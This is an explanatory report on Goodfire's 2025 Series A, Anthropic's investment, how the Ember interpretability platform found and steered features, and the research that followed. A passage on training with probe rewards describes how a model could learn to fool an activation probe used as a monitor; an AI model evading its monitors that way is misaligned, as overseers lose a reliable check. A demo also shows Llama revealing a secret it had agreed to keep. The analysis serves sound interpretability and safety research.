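# Goodfire's $50 million Series A and Anthropic's first startup investment (April 2025)

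## Goodfire, its investors and the terms of the round

On 17 April 2025 Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the internal workings of AI models, announced a $50 million Series A, the first large round of venture capital a startup raises after its seed round. Menlo Ventures led the round. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reportedly put in about $1 million, its first direct investment in another company.

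Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network by finding which internal parts produce which behaviour. Developers train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than writing its rules themselves, so they can build one that works without knowing how it works. While the network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. A single activation tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the activations (fixed patterns across many of them) that correspond to a recognisable concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. If x stands for the activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder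 learns many directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly all of the coefficients f at zero for any given input. Those above zero indicate which concepts are active. An engineer can then change the model's behaviour by raising or lowering a coefficient while the model runs, which is called steering.

Businesses might pay for Goodfire's work because rewriting a misbehaving model's instructions or retraining it on new examples doesn't reveal what went wrong. In Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, said Fortune 500 companies had asked how their language models reached bad answers and how to correct them. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner behind the investment, said in the same article that some law and finance firms cannot use a model at all if they cannot account for its decisions. Research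 laboratories are also potential buyers. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, had trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA and worked with Goodfire to find out what biology the model had learned. Ho called current methods of intervening inside models "crude" and "not precise".

### Founding and seed money

Ho argued for this sort of company before he had one, in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, published in December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He had left RippleMatch, the recruiting-software company he co-founded, because he worried about catastrophic risk from AI. He did not think for-profit companies were inherently better than nonprofits or regulation. He argued mostly from resources, saying that venture capital lets an organisation grow faster than donations would and that a company attracts people whom a nonprofit would not. He also expected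 there to be customers, guessing by analogy with finance and cybersecurity that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go on risk and compliance. He thought a startup could begin with customers' everyday safety problems and be well placed to work on the long-term ones later.

"Interpretability software" was one entry in a list of about a dozen business ideas. Ho thought it was "quite early" for the field and expected that a seller would have to give the software away as open source and charge for support and security. Goodfire instead hosted its interpretability platform, Ember, and charged for it by use.

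The best objection came in the comments under the post, from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Hobbhahn worried that companies would drift away from safety, because the pressures towards profit are "much more tangible than the forces pulling towards safety" and each small concession to them is easy to justify at the time. He imagined a company that sets out to test the most dangerous models, notices that only a few organisations build those, and gradually moves to selling tests to the many firms with ordinary ones. Ho agreed that the business model had to fit the mission. Another commenter replied that most safety work lacks money anyway, so the alternative is often not an unconstrained nonprofit. That seems a fair answer to the claim that nonprofits do better work, but it doesn't address the risk of drift.

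The safeguard Ho recommended was the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. He allowed that stronger structures might be preferable but thought investors would balk at them, because OpenAI's unusual board had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before, and he had returned within days. Goodfire adopted the form Ho recommended. Its mission, as stated on its *About Us* page, is to understand and "thoughtfully design superintelligent AI".

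Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024 and names three founders. Ho became chief executive, and Dan Balsam, the founding engineer at RippleMatch, became chief technology officer. Tom McGrath, who had co-founded the interpretability team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave the company its scientific standing. He left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next, because he wanted to start a company that would make interpretability useful. He met the other two founders after writing a document that matched many of their views.

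The $7 million seed round followed on 15 August 2024 and was Goodfire's first substantial outside funding. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, named Lightspeed Venture Partners as the lead investor. Work-Bench and South Park Commons also took part, as did Menlo Ventures, Bluebirds Capital, Mythos Ventures, Juniper Ventures and a number of individuals. Work-Bench had already backed Ho at RippleMatch, and had known him for more than eight years by Goodfire's Series B.

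### The Series A

Eight months after its seed round, Goodfire raised seven times as much. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* listed Menlo as the lead investor, followed by Lightspeed Venture Partners, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons and unnamed "other notable investors". Menlo, Lightspeed, Work-Bench and South Park Commons were investing for the second time. Das joined Goodfire's board of directors, and wrote in Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that it was his first board seat.

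By then the company had also hired Lee Sharkey and Nick Cammarata. Sharkey was a pioneer of sparse autoencoders for language models and a co-founder of Apollo Research. Cammarata had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. He had praised Goodfire's team in its seed announcement, when he was still an outside researcher.

Goodfire said it would use the money mainly to expand its research and develop Ember with customers. It also promised joint projects with developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) and further research previews on image, reasoning and scientific models. Fast Company reported that Goodfire already had some income from sending field teams to help clients understand and control their own models.

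Goodfire's valuation is less certain than the amount it raised. Venture investors buy newly issued shares, and the agreed valuation determines how much of the company they get. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo published a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investment, or a post-money valuation, which includes it. Contrary Research reports a valuation of $200 million without specifying which kind. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* gives $250 million. The two figures may describe the same deal, since a company worth $200 million before the round would be worth $250 million after adding $50 million. The new investors together bought 20% of Goodfire if $200 million was the pre-money value, or 25% if it was the post-money value. AIM Research's figure slightly favors the pre-money reading, but the article cites no source for it and is probably wrong about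 how Anthropic invested.

### Anthropic's $1 million and the Anthology Fund

The $1 million figure comes from an unnamed source in an article that the technology news outlet The Information published on the day of the announcement. Goodfire and Menlo both named Anthropic as an investor that day, but neither said how much it invested. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'* repeated The Information's report that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup, but left out the amount. AIM Research repeated the $1 million figure and added that the cheque "came via the Anthology Fund".

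Menlo and Anthropic had launched that fund on 17 July 2024, with $100 million for young AI companies. Anthropic's launch announcement described it as "financed by Menlo", while Anthropic would give each startup access to its products and research and $25,000 of credit for using its models. Tim Tully, a Menlo partner, told TechCrunch (*Menlo Ventures and Anthropic team up on a $100M AI fund*, 2024) that the capital came from a $1.35 billion fund that Menlo had raised the previous November, and The Information gave the same origin. Menlo's press office then said, however, that the firm was still discussing the exact source with its limited partners, the outside investors whose money it manages. Menlo had also been an investor in Anthropic since early 2023 and had become one of its largest backers.

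The fund offered investments of $100,000 or more to startups from pre-seed to Series A. Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*, the page for applicants, listed trust and safety tools among five areas of interest and did not require startups to build on Claude. Menlo used the fund for its part in Goodfire's seed round, which Goodfire announced four weeks after the fund's launch. Das later described Goodfire as the first company to "graduate" from the fund to a full Series A.

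Anthropic had a connection to Goodfire through the fund from the summer of 2024 but, judging by the launch terms, had not put any cash into the company. Das wrote that Anthropic joined the round in April 2025 by making its "first direct investment into another company". This contradicts AIM Research, but Das is a much more reliable source because his firm runs the fund and would know if the money had come from it. Goodfire and Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised it on the deal, both listed Anthropic as an investor in its own name, alongside Menlo. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "our investment in Goodfire" in his statement for the announcement.

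AIM Research's version is also hard to reconcile with its own claim that the investment was a first. A cheque from the Anthology Fund would have been Menlo's money, and the fund had already backed Goodfire at the seed stage. The confusion is understandable, because Das himself described the fund as one that Menlo "co-lead[s]" with Anthropic. The one remaining uncertainty is that Menlo's remark to TechCrunch about its limited partners left the fund's final make-up open in July 2024, but nothing published since suggests that Anthropic became one of them. The direct purchase is much better supported, though the amount still rests on one anonymous source.

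### The size of the stake

One million dollars is 2% of a $50 million round. If Goodfire was worth $200 million post-money, it bought 0.5% of the company.

That percentage shrank at the next round, although the stake gained value. On 5 February 2026 Goodfire announced a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* named B Capital as the lead and listed Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt "and others" as participants. The $1.25 billion looks like a post-money figure, since Work-Bench described the round as "bringing the company's valuation to $1.25B" and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) described the company as "now valued" at that sum.

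On that reading, the new investors received 150/1,250, or 12%, of the enlarged company, and each existing shareholder's percentage fell to 88% of what it had been. Anthropic's holding went from 0.5% to 0.44%. At $1.25 billion, that is worth $5.5 million on paper, five and a half times its original value in under ten months. If the $200 million was pre-money, Anthropic started with 0.4%, fell to about 0.35% and held shares worth $4.4 million.

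This calculation assumes that nothing else diluted Anthropic's stake between the rounds or during the second one. Small extra investments would hardly matter. The seed, Series A and Series B add up to $207 million, while the headline of Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* gives total funding as $209 million. Even if the missing $2 million all came in just after the Series A, at the same price, it would have reduced Anthropic's stake by only a hundredth. Shares set aside for employees could matter more, since companies often enlarge that reserve when they raise money. A hypothetical new reserve of 5% of the company at the Series B would leave Anthropic with about 0.42%, worth $5.2 million.

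It also assumes that Anthropic bought no more shares. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the Series B investors, and *Goodfire* (Chowdhry, 2026), which sorts the investors into existing and new ones, lists it in neither group. The words "and others" leave some room for doubt, because keeping a full 0.5% would have cost Anthropic only about $750,000, which could easily go unlisted in a $150 million round. But Goodfire put Anthropic near the top of its list in 2025 for a cheque of about that size, so it seems unlikely to have omitted the name if it could have used it again.

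These sums are small for Anthropic, which had announced a $3.5 billion round of its own the month before the Goodfire deal. That would be true even at a far higher price for Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered paying $5 billion or more for the whole company. At $5 billion, a 0.44% stake would be worth $22 million.

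## How Ember worked and what became of it

Goodfire opened Ember in December 2024 as a hosted service built around two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. A developer could send either model a prompt, see which features were active while it replied, change some of them and save the altered model as a "variant". Ember accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's interface, according to Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide, so a company that already used OpenAI's models could try it without rewriting much code.

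### From activations to labelled features

Goodfire had worked out the method on an older model, Llama 3 8B, for a public demonstration in September 2024. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how engineers ran text through the model and recorded its activations at one layer for every token (a word or part of a word). They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these recordings, shuffled so that a batch wouldn't consist of neighbouring words from the same conversation.

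Goodfire got its best results from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Web text also produced interesting features, but they were less useful for changing how a chatbot behaves. Goodfire guessed that many of the features that control behaviour, such as answering in a certain style, are active on the special formatting markers in a chat, which ordinary web pages don't contain.

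The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the activations x into a list of coefficients f, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation x̂ of the activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The list f is usually much longer than x, so each concept can have its own entry. Many researchers subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which gives f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc). Both versions can compute the same functions, because the extra term, −W_enc b_dec, is a constant that can be included in b_enc.

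Training adjusts all these numbers to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by a number β that the engineers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once to copy x, and none of them would need to mean anything. A higher β leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. The autoencoders behind Ember averaged 91 active features for the 8B Llama model and 121 for the 70B, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. They take their input from layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model, both about three-fifths of the way through the network.

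The copy, x̂, never matches x exactly. Goodfire measured the effect of this error by replacing x with x̂ and checking how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that their autoencoders captured only "a fraction of model computation" and that they did not know whether this was a basic limit of the method.

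An autoencoder finds features but doesn't name them, so Goodfire collected passages that activated each feature, weakly as well as strongly, and asked Claude to label what the passages had in common. Goodfire then tested each label by giving a language model one passage that activated the feature and one that didn't, and asking it to use the label to tell which was which. A harder test compared each feature with ten others that had similar labels. Goodfire also filtered out harmful features, many of them about graphic criminal content. These and the "dead" features, which never activated, together made up about 30% of the smaller Llama's features and 3.5% of the larger one's.

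### Finding features and changing them

Ember gave users three ways to find the features they wanted. With feature search, they typed a description and got back features with a similar meaning. With contrastive search, according to Contrary Research, they supplied two sets of chats, pairing each unwanted reply with a wanted one. Ember then looked for the features that distinguished the two sets and ranked them by relevance to a description of the desired behaviour. With automatic steering, which Goodfire called Auto Steer, users gave only a short request, and Ember chose the features and how far to change them.

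Goodfire took some care that changing one feature wouldn't disturb everything else. Simply replacing x with the autoencoder's copy would throw away whatever the copy had missed. Goodfire therefore kept the error, ε = x − x̂, and added it back after the edit. If f̃ is the edited list of coefficients, the new activations are:

x̃ = W_dec f̃ + b_dec + ε = x + W_dec(f̃ − f)

Changing only one coefficient moves the activations along that feature's direction by the amount of the change. Suppose x has two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0 adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), so the activation moves to (1.48, 1.14). The model computes its remaining layers from the new values. In a real Llama model, x has thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

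In Ember, the user wrote this edit as variant.set(feature, z), where z was the strength. McGrath and colleagues wrote that the command would "simply increase the selected feature's value", so it is unclear whether z replaced the old coefficient or was added to it. Adding 1.0 in the example would give (1.6, 1.3). The strengths were probably not raw coefficients, since in the September demonstration Goodfire scaled edits to run between plus and minus the highest value it had seen for the feature. A user could set a negative coefficient to block a concept, although the encoder can't produce one.

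Edits could also be conditional. Goodfire showed users how to turn up Llama's joke features whenever it talked like a pirate, and how to stop the reply if the pirate features rose above 0.75. Contrary Research describes a more practical example that interrupted the model when a feature for Coca-Cola became strong, gave it extra information about the brand, and let it finish the reply.

### Sorting text and painting pictures

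Some uses required no steering. One of Goodfire's examples found sarcastic tweets by adding up the activations of several sarcasm features and keeping every tweet that scored above 1.0. In the launch announcement, Goodfire described a classifier for financial sentiment that used three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The classifier fed these into a decision tree, which sorts items by a series of thresholds, and reached 75% accuracy.

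Anyone can read the tree and see why it classified an article as it did. But the 75% accuracy is hard to judge because Goodfire gave no figure for an ordinary prompt or a fine-tuned model on the same task. Partial ownership stakes also have no obvious connection to good or bad news, so the tree may have picked up a quirk of that dataset.

Engineers could use the same readings to investigate a mistake. Goodfire's Mark Bissell demonstrated this at a 2025 AI Engineer conference. He gave Llama his email address and told it to keep the address secret. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. Ember let him select a token in the reply and examine the features at that point. AI Engineer's write-up distinguishes this ability to inspect and change one failure from the software-style guarantees that Goodfire was aiming for. Bissell also argued that working on a model directly could avoid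 the cost of having a second language model check its output. According to AI Engineer, his examples included detecting personal information in several languages at Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company and early Ember partner.

Paint with Ember, which Goodfire released in May 2025, applied steering to images. Users painted concepts such as a horse or a boat onto a canvas, and the app changed the activations of the image generator SDXL-Turbo in the corresponding places. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains that the app worked on an early layer that determines the overall composition. At that layer, the generator divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, and Goodfire's autoencoder could describe each patch with any of 10,240 features.

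This was a BatchTopK autoencoder, a type Goodfire also used on the DNA model Evo 2. During training, it keeps the n × k largest coefficients across a batch of n inputs and sets the rest to zero, which replaces the sparsity penalty. Goodfire chose k = 10, so a patch gets ten features on average, but some get more than others.

A picture could still have hundreds of active features, too many to paint with, so the app grouped them into "factors". It took a table with 256 rows, one per patch, and 10,240 columns, one per feature, and approximated it as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. One recorded how strongly each factor appeared in each patch, and the other recorded which features made up each factor. With three factors, one picture separated into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. To paint more horse, a user raised the horse factor in the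 chosen patches. Users could also adjust the features within a factor, for instance to make a sailboat look more like a ship with large sails.

Some of the features adapted well to new subjects. When Goodfire applied one for "hands on face in distress" to a monkey, the monkey touched its face with its own paws rather than human hands.

### Where steering failed

Labels were one weak point, especially for the most influential features. Many of these were active on punctuation or formatting markers, where the model seems to store information about the surrounding text. Claude tended to label them as features for the punctuation itself, so a user searching by meaning could easily miss them. Paint with Ember had a similar problem with features tied to position. One was active only in the four corners of an image, and Goodfire warned that the pictures and labels for such features were often misleading.

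Goodfire found that some sensibly labelled features steered the model reliably when a user changed them, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It guessed that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an edit at one layer changes only part of the concept. Duplicate features were another problem. Training does little to prevent an autoencoder from learning the same concept twice, because the sparsity penalty is the same for two features at 0.5 as for one at 1.0. Turning up one copy normally worked, but suppressing a behaviour often required turning down several.

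Strong edits damaged the model's answers in ways unrelated to the intended change. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4 a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still correct, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1.0 many were wrong, and the model was converting astronomical quantities into nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false.

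Claude, which graded the replies, still gave the last one a high score. McGrath and colleagues had asked it to judge whether the reply was coherent and sounded like a pirate, and the reply met both criteria. They suggested adding a check for accuracy. The result is a reason to be careful with Goodfire's other steering scores too, because the company also had Claude grade the autoencoders it released in January 2025 on coherence and relevance to the task.

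Ember's two main uses, steering and classification, also seemed to need different autoencoders. McGrath and colleagues found that steering worked better with smaller, sparser autoencoders near the middle of a model, and thought that classification would probably benefit from larger ones nearer the beginning or end. Ember used one autoencoder per Llama model for both. The word "crude", which Ho used in his April 2025 interview with Fast Company, was therefore a fair description of Ember, which Goodfire had been selling for four months.

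### What Ember could earn

Ember's published prices could not have supported a company of Goodfire's size. Contrary Research lists them as $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger, counting both input and output tokens. Each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer running at that limit nonstop for a year would use about 26.3 billion tokens, which would cost $49,932 on the larger model or $9,198 on the smaller. A customer that hit the limit only during a 40-hour working week would spend about $12,000 a year on the larger model.

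About a thousand organisations would have had to use the larger model at full capacity for a year to bring in as much as the Series A. Big customers may have negotiated higher limits, but Contrary Research took the limits as a sign that computing power was the main constraint. Automatic steering was limited to 30 requests a minute, compared with 1,000 for ordinary search.

The field teams that Goodfire sent to clients were a more promising source of income. Goodfire has not published revenue figures for them, but *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, puts the price of the company's staffed research projects at up to seven figures. A $1 million project would bring in as much as 20 organisations using Ember at the limit for a year. Projects may have been cheaper in 2025, but even a $100,000 project would have brought in twice the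 most that one organisation could spend through the public interface in a year. It seems very likely that most of Goodfire's revenue came from this work, although it required far more staff time.

### The closure and Silico

Goodfire said in a note dated February 2026, added to its September 2024 article, that it had deprecated both the demo and the API, meaning it no longer supported them for general use. The note gives no reason.

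Low revenue and the cost of keeping up with new models are both plausible explanations. A sparse autoencoder fits one layer of one model, so each new model needs new recordings, training and labels, and sometimes new methods. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* reported that steering DeepSeek's R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, "required some novel insights". By February 2026 Ember's better model was 14 months old, and companies that trained their own models had little use for features from Llama.

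Goodfire kept Ember for selected partners, which was consistent with its statement at the Series A that it would develop the platform "in partnership with customers". In its Series B announcement, also in February 2026, Goodfire described its platform as a "model design environment". Outside researchers lost a convenient service, but they could still make the same kind of edits with enough hardware and a copy of the two underlying Llama autoencoders, which Goodfire had published in January 2025.

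The commercial successor, Silico, launched on 30 April 2026. It began as an internal tool and is meant for customers who train or fine-tune their own models, including models for biology and robotics. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. The agent can, for example, look for signs of undertraining or check whether a prediction depends on an accidental pattern in the data. Verdantix, a research firm, reports that individual researchers can download Silico for macOS and that companies can run an enterprise version on their own infrastructure.

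Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution, with cheaper access planned for safety researchers. A company with five users pays $60,000 a year, more than any organisation could have spent on Ember at its published prices and limits. Goodfire would need about 83 users for a year to match the revenue from a $1 million research project, but it supplies far less labour because the agent does much of its field teams' former work.

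Silico still offers a way to break a model down into features, but by late 2026 some Goodfire researchers were arguing that a network's individual neurons were understandable enough to study directly. Cammarata argued this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as did Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

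## What the funded research found, and how far it is accepted

It is fair to credit the Series A with work that Goodfire published between 17 April 2025, when it announced the round, and 5 February 2026, when it announced the Series B. Earlier research helped persuade the investors, and later research also drew on Series B money. These dates are only a rough guide, because experiments take months and outsiders sometimes share the cost. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) came out in the same month as the Series B, so Series A money probably funded most of the work, though another company, Prime Intellect, supplied some of the computing power.

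### Evo 2 and DeepSeek R1

Two of Goodfire's best-known results came too early for the Series A to have paid for them. One concerned Evo 2, a DNA model the Arc Institute released in February 2025. It predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version, then worked with Arc's biologists to look for features that matched known biology.

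DNA is in one way a better test of the method than chat. Biologists have already marked the genes and other structures in many genomes, so Goodfire could check where a feature was active against those annotations instead of relying on a language model to judge its label. It found features for protein-coding regions and for the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene's RNA copy that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out). Some features tracked the shapes that proteins fold into, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. The gene-structure features also worked on woolly mammoth DNA, which was not in the training data.

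Biologists already knew about all of these structures, so the matches were good evidence that the method works on a DNA model, but not discoveries. After the Series A, Goodfire returned to Evo 2 and reported in August 2025 that the model places bacterial species along a curved surface in its activations, where distance roughly follows evolutionary relatedness. A shape like that is easy to miss in a list of separate features. By March 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam and McGrath were describing a general shift at Goodfire from sparse autoencoders to the geometry of activations.

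The other early result, on DeepSeek's R1, came out days before the Series A. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full model and found features for steps in its reasoning, such as backtracking after a mistake. Steering R1 with these features worked only after the stock phrase that opens its reasoning, and strengthening a feature too much could make the model return to its original behaviour.

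Menlo presented Goodfire as the only lab able to interpret R1, which goes beyond the evidence. Goodfire does seem to have been the first to publish sparse autoencoders for the full model, which was hard because R1 has 671 billion parameters. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho, cites work at that scale as a sign that the technique can handle real models. But DeepSeek had released R1's weights, so any lab with enough hardware could have recorded its activations. Other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on a much smaller model distilled from R1. The biggest labs also had their own models to study and little reason to publish on a competitor's. Goodfire kept working on large models, and in February 2026 it described how it had recorded activations from one with a trillion parameters.

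### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's study of January 2026, which falls within the Series A period, went further than the first Evo 2 work because it proposed something biologists had not already established. Goodfire's partner, Prima Mente, had built Pleiades, a model that reads DNA fragments in the blood and can help predict whether a person has Alzheimer's. Goodfire found that the predictions depended heavily on the length of the fragments. It then built a much simpler classifier around fragment length and reported that the signal also held in a second group of patients.

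A simple measurement like this has the advantage that a doctor or biologist can check it without trusting the original model. Researchers already used fragment lengths to look for cancer, but the link to Alzheimer's is new and still needs larger trials. The way a clinic stores and processes blood can change the fragments in a sample, so a model could pick up differences between clinics as well as between patients.

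### Training a model on its own internal signals

*Features as Rewards* better shows what Goodfire hoped to sell to AI developers. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. This works well for mathematics and code because a program can easily check the result. It is much harder to apply to hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, because somebody has to look up every claim.

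Prasad and colleagues got around this by using the model's own activations, which often contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model's written answer is wrong. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in the answers and searched the web to judge each one. Prasad and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict Gemini's judgements.

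One probe finds the claims in a new answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If the estimate is high enough, Gemma has to reconsider the claim in a separate context and decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and the corrections. The reward is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × p

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that Gemma has properly dealt with the error. The original Gemma rates the reply's legibility and relevance. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a true but illegible correction scores very low. Prasad and colleagues also pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, since retracting a claim is easier than fixing it.

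The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but three separate effects contributed to that figure:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer.
- 13 points came from the errors that the corrections themselves resolved.

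A developer who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get only the 10 points. The original Gemma, with no reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% when it had the monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. The training probably accounts for less than half of the headline number. The system also generated 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and picked the best. Even then, it caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. It fixed 22% of those it caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

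The training had few side effects. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. Using the probes to choose among 256 possible corrections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's written grades of its own work.

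One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results. If Gemini consistently made errors on some kind of claim, the trained model would learn those errors and the evaluation would count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

A more general objection applies to any training on internal signals. A probe is useful as a monitor partly because the model hasn't been trained to score well on it. Once developers add that training, the model may learn to produce activations that score well while behaving as badly as before, which would make the probe useless as a monitor.

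Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The frozen copy processes the trained model's text, and the probes measure the resulting activations. The trained model can't raise its score by rearranging its own internals, because the probes don't measure them during the reward step. It could still learn wording that misleads the frozen copy, which is one reason for the checks on legibility and relevance. In practice, the grades Gemini gave improved as training progressed. The probes also chose equally good corrections when run on the trained model's own activations, so training had not visibly degraded them.

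This result is convincing for one 12-billion-parameter model trained for 360 steps, but Prasad and colleagues accept that it might change with more optimisation. Using the same method against deception would also be riskier. An evaluator can look up a factual claim, and so find out if the probe has stopped working, but has no comparable way to check whether a model is honest about its intentions.

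### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

None of the probes in *Features as Rewards* needed a sparse autoencoder. Prasad and colleagues had labelled examples of what they were looking for, and in that situation a probe is often the better tool.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which McGrath had co-founded, reached this conclusion in March 2025, the month before the Series A. It tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. Simple probes on the raw activations did better than classifiers built from the autoencoder's features, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a wider change, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team would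 work on problems that mattered directly for the safety of advanced AI, and judge its methods by measured progress on them. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later.

Researchers had known for some time that sparse autoencoders lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at just one layer with an autoencoder's copy usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Ember avoided this damage when steering by adding back the part of the activations that the autoencoder's copy missed.

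DeepMind's result doesn't rule out every use of sparse autoencoders. They can find concepts that nobody has thought to label, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. This made them attractive for work on Evo 2. In July 2025, Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* still listed sparse autoencoders first among the field's current methods, though it said other approaches might offer alternatives.

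### The case for reading neurons directly

Fifteen months later, a Goodfire researcher argued against the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. Neurons are a network's built-in units, each with a single activation. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting them one by one because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons. If so, researchers must first separate the concepts, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to do that.

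Cammarata thinks the field, himself included, misread the evidence. A famous neuron in the 2014-era image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now believes it was detecting a V shape that they share. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

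He also made a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, around 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. An OpenAI project he had started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warned against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, because it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

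The essay drew both excitement and criticism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. He has also mocked the older method, sparse autoencoders, in a comic verse on his Stanford web page, *Methodological disaster zone*, which predicts that "causal methods" will win. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models and that the essay misleads the public about this. Neel Nanda, lead author of DeepMind's pragmatic statement, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that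 some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

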